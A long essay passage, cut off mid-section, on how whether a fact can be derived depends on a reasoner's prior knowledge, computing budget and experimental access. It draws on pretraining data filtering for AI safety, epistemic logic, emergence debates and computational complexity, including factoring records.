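# Derivable in principle, derivable in practice: how what can be worked out depends on the reasoner

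## What does it mean that a fact can be worked out?

A fact is derivable when someone who does not yet have it can reach it by reasoning from what they already know. Nobody needs to look up 347 × 862, because anyone who can multiply will find that it is 299,114. But to learn the year a particular footbridge opened, one has to read it somewhere or ask someone who remembers. Philosophers and computer scientists have long been interested in where the line between these two kinds of fact lies. The question has recently become practical too, because developers of artificial intelligence have begun to keep hazardous knowledge out of their systems by removing it from the text they learn from, which achieves little if a system can work out the removed facts.

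### How a language model learns, and what filtering removes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model, a program that produces text. Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, they feed the text to a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and when the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and whatever the model learns about chemistry or cricket is stored in the weights. A shorter phase, post-training, then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding good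 answers. When people use the finished model, it may write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Many current models do this, which uses more computing per question and lets them solve harder problems.

In pretraining data filtering, developers remove chosen documents or passages before they first train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists two alternatives that come later: training a finished model to refuse certain questions, and "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge the model has already acquired.

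O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training documents in two steps. They first checked every document against a list of specialist terms. Documents with two or more of those terms went to a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous text from ordinary biology, and the researchers dropped any that scored above a threshold. About 92 percent of the documents passed the word list and skipped the classifier, so filtering used less than one percent of the computing that went into training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, settled on a version without a word list, in which a classifier scored every document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents, since an unwanted sentence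 often sits in an otherwise harmless document.

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering. These laboratories usually remove a broad category of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. Developers choose categories like these without considering whether the model could reconstruct the missing material.

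### The proposed rule

Filtering out broad categories of data also removes useful material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it would remove over 8 percent of the training data, and much of what it removed would be science that students and doctors want a model to know.

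Several groups have therefore argued for removing less. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological content into three tiers and proposes excluding only the narrowest, a tiny share of the field, from training data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) similarly proposes restricting access to a narrow set of data, keeping almost everything else open, and reviewing the restrictions regularly.

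One candidate rule for picking the narrow set is to keep general science and remove the particular facts that cannot be worked out from it. General science is valuable, and a model could use it to rebuild missing facts that follow easily from it, so deleting those facts wastes effort. Deleting a fact that does not follow from general science leaves a gap that the model cannot fill this way.

O'Brien and colleagues come close to stating this rule. They suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is "precise in nature" and arises from a small subset of the training documents, and works much less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. But rarity and derivability are separate properties. The product 347 × 862 probably appears in very few documents, yet any model that can multiply can work it out. The year of a famous coronation appears in many documents, but a model that hasn't seen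 it can't derive it by reasoning about monarchy. Filtering by rarity will therefore only sometimes pick out the same facts as filtering by derivability.

When O'Brien announced the filtering results on a discussion forum, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a commenter objected that a model might infer the removed knowledge from its general knowledge, helped by traces scattered through news, fiction and textbooks. The commenter added that smarter models might manage this even if those at the time could not. Chen and colleagues similarly called it an open question how far anyone can target harmful scientific information, since some of it also serves good purposes.

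The commenter's point shows that a rule about what "cannot be worked out" needs to specify who is doing the working out, what they know to begin with, and how long they may take. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer. He finds no sharp boundary between what a person knows straight away and what they could know after serious thought. If even one person has no such boundary, a filter cannot assume one that is the same for everyone.

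### A definition with three parameters

We can fix the definition by adding what it leaves out, which is whoever or whatever does the deriving. We call this the *reasoner* and describe it by three things.

- *K*, its prior knowledge: everything it holds before it starts. For a chemist this means training, memory and the books on the shelf. For a language model it means what pretraining and post-training left in the weights, plus any text that the user supplies with the question.
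- *C*, its computing budget: how much calculation it can do on the problem. For a person this is hours of thought, with or without paper. For a model it is mainly the length and number of the chains of thought it can run, and any programs it can run besides.
- *E*, its experimental access: the observations it can make or order. A model that only reads and writes text has none of its own.

A fact *f* is derivable for the reasoner (*K*, *C*, *E*) if that reasoner can reach *f* with a stated level of confidence when *f* itself is not in *K*. The last condition excludes recall, so a model that has memorised the capital of Peru has not derived it.

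It helps to separate the budget from the bill. Let the *derivation cost*, written $c_p(f \mid K, E)$, be the least computing that takes a reasoner from *K* and *E* to *f* with confidence of at least *p*. If no amount of computing suffices, the cost is infinite. Two senses of "derivable" follow directly:

$$f \text{ is derivable in practice if } c_p(f \mid K, E) \le C$$

$$f \text{ is derivable in principle if } c_p(f \mid K, E) < \infty$$

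"Least" here means least among the methods that the reasoner could have chosen without knowing the answer beforehand. Otherwise, every derivation would take almost no work, because a very short and fast program could simply print the answer. The work also includes any wrong turns along the way.

Calling a fact derivable "in principle" removes only the limit on how much the reasoner can compute. What the reasoner knows still matters, so a fact can be derivable in principle for a reasoner who knows Newton's laws but not for one who doesn't.

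Earlier work also ties knowledge to what a particular reasoner can compute. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, discusses an approach called algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows a statement if the agent's own algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about it. The definition above adds a budget and allows for experiments.

The stated confidence does real work too, because "derive" covers three kinds of inference and only deduction carries a guarantee.

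*Deduction* derives what the premises already imply. For example, if Ron and Ginny Weasley are both children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, they are siblings. If the premises are true and the steps are sound, the conclusion is true.

*Induction* is reasoning from observed cases to a general pattern. For example, a chemist who sees boiling points rise along a series of related compounds expects the next compound to continue the trend, though it may not.

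*Abduction* is inference to a new explanation. Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. In the 1840s, two of them worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Several explanations usually fit the same evidence, so *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) requires abductive reasoning to include testable predictions that distinguish between those explanations.

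*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines the *deductive closure* of a set of facts as those facts together with everything that repeated use of a set of logical rules can add to them. A model has deeply unlearned a fact, under the paper's definition, only if the fact lies outside the closure of what the model retains. Being in that closure is derivability in principle restricted to deduction, where *K* is the retained facts and the rules, and there are no experiments. The definition places no limit on the length of the reasoning. This hardly matters for the family tree of a hundred invented people used in the paper, because the chains are short, but it would matter a great deal for arithmetic, where they can be very long.

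Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, estimate a model's confidence in each supporting fact and score a chain of facts by the lowest confidence in it. Suppose a model has 95 percent confidence that Arthur is Ron's father and 90 percent confidence that he is Ginny's. The chain implying that Ron and Ginny are siblings then scores 90 percent. The sibling fact counts as removed only if the scores for the fact itself and every chain leading to it are at or below a chosen threshold. This scoring rule tends to overstate the reliability of long chains. If the errors are independent, the probability that both premises in the example are right is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent, and a chain of twenty steps at 95 percent each is sound only about 36 percent of the time. A reasoner can therefore have every premise it needs and still reach a conclusion it should not trust, unless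 it has a way to check the result.

### Five facts

Five harmless facts show how differently the three parameters can limit what a reasoner can work out. The factoring case assumes that the number is the product of two primes of similar length, which makes it hard to factor. Rule 30 is a procedure that repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's new colour according to its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

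| Fact | What the reasoner starts from | What reaching the fact takes | What limits the reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product of two three-digit numbers | The multiplication table | Nine small multiplications and some adding | Almost nothing; without paper, memory |
| The prime factors of a 250-digit number | What a prime is; the known methods of factoring | Very heavy computing, then one multiplication to check | Computing |
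| The colour of a given cell of rule 30 after a billion steps | The rule and the starting row | Running the steps, unless there is a shortcut | Computing |
| The melting point of a newly made compound | General chemistry; data on similar compounds | Some reasoning for an estimate; a sample and a thermometer for an accurate value | Experimental access |
| A randomly chosen four-digit lock code | That it has four digits | The lock itself, or someone who knows the code | Experimental access; computing does not help |

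A child who knows what a prime number is knows enough, in principle, to factor the 250-digit number by trying every possible divisor up to its square root. There are around 10<sup>125</sup> numbers in that range, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With better methods, a large computing cluster can factor the number, but a person with a pencil still can't. So the same fact is derivable in practice for one reasoner and only in principle for another, even if both have read the same mathematics. Factoring reverses multiplication, so anyone who has found the factors can multiply them together to be sure they are right.

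The rule 30 cell is a similar case. *K* contains everything needed to work it out; the rule fits on one line and the starting row can be a single black cell. But the pattern can widen by one cell on each side at every step, so computing a billion steps directly means working out about 10<sup>18</sup> cells.

Whether the compound's melting point can be worked out depends on how precisely it is stated. Data on related compounds may support, by induction and with reasonable confidence, a melting point somewhere between 80 and 160 degrees. Deriving a value of 118.5 degrees, give or take half a degree, takes a different amount of work. The compound's structure and the laws of quantum mechanics presumably determine the answer. If so, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate it without a sample. For everyone else, measuring it in the laboratory takes an afternoon and is much less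 work than the calculation.

The lock code is the clearest example of a fact that no one can work out by thinking alone. All 10,000 codes are equally likely, so a reasoner who thinks about them for a century still has only a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the right one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives randomly generated access keys as an example of data with a negligible amount to learn in it. But someone who can try codes on the lock, at ten seconds per attempt, will open it in under 28 hours.

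A fact that looks random does not necessarily belong in the lock code's row. Finzi and colleagues stress that whether data look random or structured depends on how much computing power the observer has. Their standard example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. Without the seed, an observer with realistic computing power cannot tell a good generator's output from coin tosses. But an unlimited reasoner who knew the program and had seen enough of the output could try every seed, keep the one that matched, and predict the rest. So although the later digits look like lock codes, they belong with the prime factors, as facts that are derivable in principle but not in practice.

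A developer who applied the proposed rule to this table would delete the lock code and keep the product. To decide about the prime factors, the developer would have to know what computing resources the model can use. The melting point is a further complication because the reasoner may be the model and its user together. A model with no laboratory may supply the chemistry and the calculation while its user supplies the sample and the thermometer, and together they can establish facts that neither could alone.

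## Is derivability a relation between statements or a fact about a reasoner?

One could object that a definition of derivability shouldn't include a reasoner. In logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if there is no possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and this definition doesn't mention anyone doing the reasoning. On this view, a fact either follows from general science or it doesn't, just as a number is either prime or not. What a particular person or machine manages to work out is a separate matter for psychologists and engineers.

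### The case for leaving the reasoner out

In the 1630s Pierre de Fermat wrote that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two others, and that the same holds for every higher power. Mathematicians tried for more than 350 years to prove him right before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. The theorem had followed from the axioms of mathematics all along, and few people would say that it began to follow only when Wiles proved it. Likewise, when two mathematicians disagree about a proof, they look for a faulty step, because they assume that the proof either works for both of them or fails for both.

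The philosopher Carl Hempel took this view in 1945, and *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) quotes his passage as its standard expression. Hempel wrote that a theorem asserts nothing "objectively or theoretically new" compared with the postulates it is derived from, but that it can be "psychologically new" because people may not have noticed what they had committed themselves to.

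A definition that counts the computation required also needs this relation. Asking how much work it takes to find a number's prime factors assumes that the factors exist, and they are the same for a schoolchild and a computing cluster. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", whatever follows from a set of premises has a finite proof. A reasoner with unlimited time could find that proof by trying every possible proof in turn, so whatever follows in this logic is also derivable in principle.

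### Knowing everything that follows

Problems arise when we try to describe what someone knows using only logical consequence. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, took its modern form from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls the field's foundational text. Hintikka treated knowledge as a way of narrowing down possibilities. Before you open the curtains, it may or may not have snowed, and afterwards only one possibility is left. On this account, you know a statement if it is true in every scenario your knowledge leaves open.

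If someone knows the axioms of arithmetic, the axioms are true in every scenario that person's knowledge leaves open. Every theorem, however long its proof, is true wherever the axioms are true, so it is true in all those scenarios too, and by the definition the person knows it. Philosophers call this result *logical omniscience*. It would mean that a child who has learned what multiplication is already knows the prime factors of every 250-digit number.

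Hintikka's defence, according to the course notes *Epistemic Logic*, was to read "knows" as something like "could know", meaning that a denial would be logically inconsistent with other things the person knows. This makes the odd results much less odd, but the logic then describes what is derivable in principle, by deduction, from a person's knowledge, rather than what the person knows. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on logical omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's replies to the problem fail. Algorithmic knowledge, the approach that Halpern and Pucella discuss, avoids the problem by making knowledge depend on the reasoner again.

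### The scandal of deduction

The same gap appears in the theory of information. A common way to measure how much a statement *P* tells us is by how improbable it was:

$$\mathrm{INF}(P) = -\log_2 \Pr(P)$$

Learning that the first digit of the random four-digit lock code is 7 leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 possible codes, which gives about 3.3 bits of information. Learning the whole code gives about 13.3 bits. But the statement that 347 × 862 = 299,114 is true in every possible situation, so it has probability 1 and carries zero bits. Likewise, if *Q* follows from *P*, then "if *P*, then *Q*" is true in every possible situation and carries zero bits, so by this measure Wiles's proof gave mathematicians no information.

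In a 1926 address on Francis Bacon, the philosopher C. D. Broad hoped that induction would one day cease to be "the scandal of Philosophy", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. Hintikka replied in 1973 that there was an equally disquieting scandal of deduction. He wrote that any clever first-year student will ask what logic and mathematics are for if deduction gives us nothing new. Michael Dummett said it was obviously "nonsense" that whoever accepts the axioms already knows the theorems.

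Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. *Depth information* depends only on what follows from what, so deduction never increases it. No procedure can calculate it in every case. *Surface information* can always be calculated, and it grows as the reasoner works. But he applied the distinction only to some inferences in first-order logic. He thought propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", was trivial because a mechanical procedure settles every question in it.

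D'Agostino and Floridi reject that last step. The textbook way to check whether a conclusion follows is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. For 300 statements it would need about 10<sup>90</sup> rows, far too many for any computer. Other methods are fast in many cases, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. It is odd to call information "contained" in the premises if no one has a practical way to get it out.

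### Grading inferences by depth

D'Agostino and Floridi's repair is to grade inferences by how far the reasoner has to go beyond the premises. Some steps use only information already in hand, while others require the reasoner to suppose something temporarily, see what follows, and then drop the supposition. They call the content of such a supposition *virtual information* because the premises do not contain it.

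Arguments at depth 0 use no suppositions. For example, either Ann or Ben has the key, and Ann doesn't, so Ben does. Anyone who understands "or" can take this step. D'Agostino and Floridi compare it to the easy moves in a sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one choice for a cell. An argument at this depth can still be long. One of their examples has seven premises and reaches its conclusion in eleven steps.

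Depth 1 allows a supposition. Say that Ann or Ben has the key, that if Ann has it the shed is open, and that if Ben has it the shed is open. In symbols:

$$P \lor Q,\quad P \to R,\quad Q \to R \;\vdash\; R$$

The shed is obviously open, but no depth-0 rule lets the reasoner conclude this, because the premises don't settle who has the key. So the reasoner supposes that Ann has it, and finds that the shed is open. Then the reasoner supposes that Ann doesn't have it. In that case Ben does, and the shed is also open. The shed is open either way, so the reasoner can drop both suppositions and keep the conclusion.

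At depth 2, a reasoner can make one supposition inside another. Say that if it rains, Carla gets to work by bus when the buses are running and by taxi when they aren't. If it is dry, she cycles to work when her bicycle works and walks there when it is broken. To show that she gets to work whatever happens, the reasoner has to suppose that it rains and, within that supposition, consider both possibilities for the buses. The reasoner then has to suppose that it is dry and do the same for the bicycle.

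In general, each new line of an argument at depth *k* must be reachable at depth *k* − 1 both from supposing some simple statement true and from supposing it false. The reasoner may make any number of suppositions one after another, because only the nesting counts. For a problem with *n* symbols, D'Agostino and Floridi give an upper limit on the work needed to decide whether a conclusion follows at depth *k*, which grows in proportion to

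$$n^{2k+2}$$

If the problem doubles in length, this limit rises 4-fold at depth 0, 16-fold at depth 1 and 64-fold at depth 2. With no cap on depth, the system proves everything that classical propositional logic proves. Separating inferences by depth removes the scandal, because a depth-0 inference tells a reasoner who understands the words nothing new, while deeper inferences can be informative and take more work to find. D'Agostino's *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes the traditional theory's ideal agent as one that real agents can approximate ever more closely as their computing resources grow. His *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents*, from the same year, surveys the approach.

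This partly reconciles the two views, because depth is a relation between statements. The shed argument has the same depth, whether 0 or 1, no matter who reads it. The reasoner matters only when we ask what depth someone can manage.

But depth, unlike the plain relation of following, can change when we add a premise that already followed from the others. Suppose we add "if Ann or Ben has the key, the shed is open". For Hempel this adds nothing, because the other premises already imply it, but it reduces the argument's depth from 1 to 0. Two reasoners whose knowledge has the same consequences may therefore need arguments of very different depths to reach the same conclusion, depending on what they have already worked out.

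The scheme has limits as a measure of difficulty. Capping the depth does not by itself make a problem manageable, since at depth 10 the upper limit for a problem with 100 symbols is about 10<sup>44</sup> steps. The hierarchy is also purely mathematical and includes no measurements of what people or machines find hard. And it covers only propositional deduction, whereas scientists mostly want to know what follows from laws of nature and a description of a physical system.

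### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), Broad asked how far the properties of a whole follow from those of its parts. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave, given a description of its construction and the general laws of springs and motion. But as far as Broad knew, one could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying samples of it, not from any amount of work on silver, chlorine or their other compounds. He called such properties *emergent*.

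Broad dismissed the difficulty of the calculation for chemists as a "trivial qualification" and imagined a "mathematical archangel" that can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemical properties are emergent, even the archangel needs a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties. If they instead follow from the laws that govern particles, the archangel can deduce nearly everything in a textbook entry on ammonia, including its ratio of three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen and how readily it dissolves in water.

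The exception is the smell. The archangel could predict the changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves. But according to Broad, it could not know that any smell would accompany them, let alone this one, unless someone told it or it had smelled ammonia itself. Even with unlimited computing power, it lacks a necessary premise, a law connecting events in nerves with smells, and calculation cannot make up for that.

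Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Logic of Explanation*, answered that calling a property unpredictable means little until we have filled in three blanks.

- *What counts as a part.* The volume of a brick wall is roughly the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules.
- *Which properties of the parts we may use.* One property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. If that is allowed, the transparency of water follows at once, and nothing is ever emergent.
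- *Which theory we have.* A wire joining copper and zinc in sulphuric acid carries a current. Someone with a theory of batteries can predict this from a description of the set-up, and someone without one can't.

They therefore redefined emergence as a relation. A property of a whole is emergent relative to a theory *T*, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a class *G* of properties if we cannot use *T* to deduce it from a full description of the parts in terms of *G*. Emergence then reflects "the scope of our knowledge at a given time", so a property that is emergent today may stop being emergent when someone finds a better theory.

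Hempel and Oppenheim gave a good counterexample to Broad. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict a new one, germanium, along with several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists did not discover it until 1886. So a chemist can learn about a substance that nobody has handled by studying others. Two years after Broad's book appeared, Walter Heitler and Fritz London also weakened his own example by using quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms.

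The smell of ammonia is a harder case. Hempel and Oppenheim's definition lets us add laws about smells to *T*, and a chemist who had smelled many related compounds might guess the smell of a new one fairly well. Broad could accept this. He claimed that such laws do not follow from microphysics, so someone would have to smell some compounds to discover them. Hempel and Oppenheim's argument shows that this claim depends on his choice of theory, but the smell is still emergent, in their terms, relative to microphysics alone.

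Both sides also assume that a derivation can take any amount of reasoning. Broad sets no limit on his archangel's reasoning. Hempel and Oppenheim make predictability relative to a theory and a body of data, which together serve as *K*, but they set no limit on the length of the deduction. So by their definition, the factors of a 250-digit number are predictable from arithmetic.

### An ideal reasoner with more premises

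The philosopher David Chalmers defends the most ambitious recent version of the objective view in *Constructing the World* (2012). He builds on Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force and position at one moment and could analyse them all. Chalmers thinks Laplace had the right idea but chose too few premises. His *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* defines a statement *S* as *a priori scrutable* from a class of truths *C* when the conditional "if *C*, then *S*" can be known with justification independent of experience. He argues that all truths are scrutable in this way from some class of truths with a small vocabulary.

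In *The Frontloading Argument*, Heck (2018) sets out the class of truths that Chalmers uses as premises. It contains the truths of physics, down to the microscopic level, and truths about what each person's experience is like. Chalmers also adds a statement that nothing relevant is missing and a few truths that locate the reasoner, such as who they are and what time it is. Broad's problem disappears because the premises include what ammonia smells like to the people who smell it.

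Whether we can work out a fact or have to look it up depends on the premises we start from. Chalmers's ideal reasoner can deduce a lock's four-digit code because the truths of physics include the position of every particle in the lock. Someone who starts from general science can't, even though the code and the logic are the same. Chalmers's thesis may well be true, but it concerns how truths depend on one another, and it doesn't help someone who has a chemistry textbook and wants to know what else they could find out.

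Even with such generous premises, it is hard to be sure that a derivation uses nothing else. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker objected that a reasoner who concludes from the microphysical facts that water is H<sub>2</sub>O also relies on the background knowledge that the world is simple. Chalmers replies with "frontloading," which moves whatever background knowledge the reasoner uses into the "if" part of the conditional, so that the reasoner no longer needs it as background. Heck worries that this may bring in the kinds of truth that Chalmers set out to derive. If someone needs moral knowledge to get from physical facts to a moral conclusion, frontloading puts moral claims in the "if" part as well as the conclusion.

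Chalmers replies that whatever is knowable at all is knowable on the basis of introspection and simple perception, and that his premises already cover both. Heck argues that this assumption, in the strong form the argument needs, already implies the conclusion when combined with a few further premises that Chalmers also relies on, so frontloading adds nothing to the argument. Heck objects only to the argument and does not try to show that the thesis is false. But the dispute shows how easily a premise goes unstated. Philosophers disagree over whether the complete truth about physics and experience is enough to derive a fact about water, and a looser phrase such as "general scientific knowledge" leaves far more room for disagreement.

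Heck also doubts that such extreme idealisation can tell us much about human thought. The philosopher Danilo Fraga Dantas argues, in a paper on a different argument of Chalmers's, that a reasoner with limits such as finite memory can only approach ideal reflection. Chalmers acknowledges in *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt*, a part of his book, that a fact about the reasoner can cause problems even for an ideal one. If a flawless mathematician hypothesises that they are unreliable at mathematics, then under that hypothesis they should not trust a proof they have just completed, although its conclusion does follow. A definition of derivability that requires the reasoner to reach a stated level of confidence has to allow for this.

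### What each view can settle

Neither the scandal of deduction nor the emergence debate gives us reason to think that what follows from a given set of premises depends on who is asking. But we can't use this objective relation to tell whether something can be worked out until we specify the premises. Suppose one chemist says that the melting point of a new compound is derivable and another says it isn't. The first may be thinking of the equations of quantum mechanics and the second of a handbook of measured values. Once they write down their premises, that part of the disagreement may disappear. They could still disagree about whether anyone can carry out the calculation, which the premises don't settle.

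A developer deciding which facts to remove from a model's training data can use the objective relation to identify facts that no model could work out, however capable, such as the lock code without the lock. But when a fact does follow, as a number's factors do, the developer still has to ask how much computing the search takes.

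## How much computing does a derivation take?

In February 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number that a security company had published in 1991 as a challenge. They reported using roughly 2,700 core-years of computing, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Tens of thousands of machines shared the work and finished it in a few months. Checking the answer takes far less work. Multiplying the two 125-digit factors by the method taught in school takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications plus the adding, which a laptop does in an instant and a person could do by hand in a few days.

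The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of a 260-digit number. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit number, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors. Part of the result can be checked by hand: the factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and the 270-digit number also ends in 391. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis had Anthropic's model Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to around 1,100 chips running at once.

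All these figures are upper limits. That much computing is enough to find the factors, but someone may discover a method that needs less.

Better methods have already greatly reduced the computing needed. The 2,700 core-years amount to about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> ticks of a processor's clock, whereas trying every divisor would take about 10<sup>125</sup> attempts. The trick is to look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. Take 1,649. Squaring 41 gives 1,681, which is 32 more than 1,649, and squaring 43 gives 1,849, which is 200 more. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² − 80² is a multiple of 1,649. That difference equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, 194 shares the factor 97, and 17 × 97 = 1,649.

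The number field sieve, which Boudot and colleagues used, is a much more elaborate way of finding such squares. It gathers a huge collection of numbers that break up into small primes, as 32 and 200 do, and then picks a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times.

### How the work grows

A single record tells us little about the next number. Computer scientists therefore study *time complexity*, the rate at which the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. For factoring, *n* is the number of digits. An algorithm takes *polynomial* time if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It takes *exponential* time if each increase of one in *n* multiplies the steps by some constant. On a computer that does a billion steps per second, the difference looks like this:

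| Size *n* | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 200 | 40 microseconds | 8 milliseconds | 5 × 10<sup>43</sup> years |

A faster computer helps some methods much more than others. With a computer a thousand times faster, the *n*³ method can handle problems ten times as large in the same time, while the 2<sup>*n*</sup> method can handle problems only larger by ten, such as 110 instead of 100. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that philosophers are wrong to treat such differences as merely practical once they know that something is computable.

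The number field sieve falls between polynomial and exponential. To factor a number *N* it takes roughly

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

steps, leaving out a correction that matters less as *N* grows. By this formula, going from 250 digits to 270 multiplies the work by about seven, where trial division would multiply it by ten billion. Going from 250 digits to the 617 digits of a 2,048-bit number, a size in common use for encryption, multiplies it by around 200 billion. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, accordingly judged that numbers of that size remained out of reach for ordinary computers. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor them in polynomial time by a method that Peter Shor found in 1994, so the cost also depends on what kind of machine the reasoner has.

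### Hard problems with easy cases

Time complexity usually describes the worst case, the hardest problem of each size. Many other problems of that size may be much easier. For example, half of all 250-digit numbers are even, so anyone can see that 2 is a factor. The people who set the factoring challenges chose their primes to rule out such shortcuts.

The difficulty of the logic problem 3-SAT varies in a similar way. The task is to decide whether *n* statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, for example "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". Trying every choice takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. Yet engineers routinely solve problems of this type with many thousands of statements, using programs called SAT solvers, because problems that arise in practice tend to have structure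 that the solvers can exploit. Occasionally a solver still fails to solve one.

Even without such structure, many cases are easy. When the conditions are generated at random, a solution almost certainly exists if there are far fewer than about 4.27 conditions per statement, and almost certainly doesn't if there are far more. In both cases, counting the conditions gives the right answer nearly every time. The difficult random problems cluster near the threshold. So a proof that a type of problem is hard in the worst case is little help in judging how hard one particular fact is to derive.

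### Difficulty that rests on conjecture

3-SAT is central to the best-known question about how much computation reasoning requires. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. It is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, this evidence is a choice of true and false values that meets all the conditions, and for factoring it is a pair of factors. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, that is, whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including factoring.

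Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that if P equals NP, someone could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. Finding such a proof would then take at most polynomially more time than reading it. P versus NP was still unsolved when Fortnow wrote in November 2026.

Claims about the difficulty of such problems therefore rest largely on conjecture. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why anyone believed these conjectures. One reason for thinking that P and NP differ was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and failed, though according to the notes this is not mathematical evidence. Another was that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. The second reason did not apply to narrower conjectures,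 such as the belief that no method can decide in many fewer than about *n*² steps whether any three of *n* whole numbers add up to zero.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero. Researchers have steadily found faster algorithms. The best proved method in August 2026 took about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. Compared with 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, that cuts the time for 100 statements from 40 trillion years to about seven minutes. But the growth is still exponential, and 200 statements would take nearly six million years.

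In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of the stronger hypotheses of this kind, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI systems at two companies disproved them. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic published another in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input, writing 14 million tokens of output. Both results came with computer-checked proofs.

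### What the refutation changed

As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly as

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

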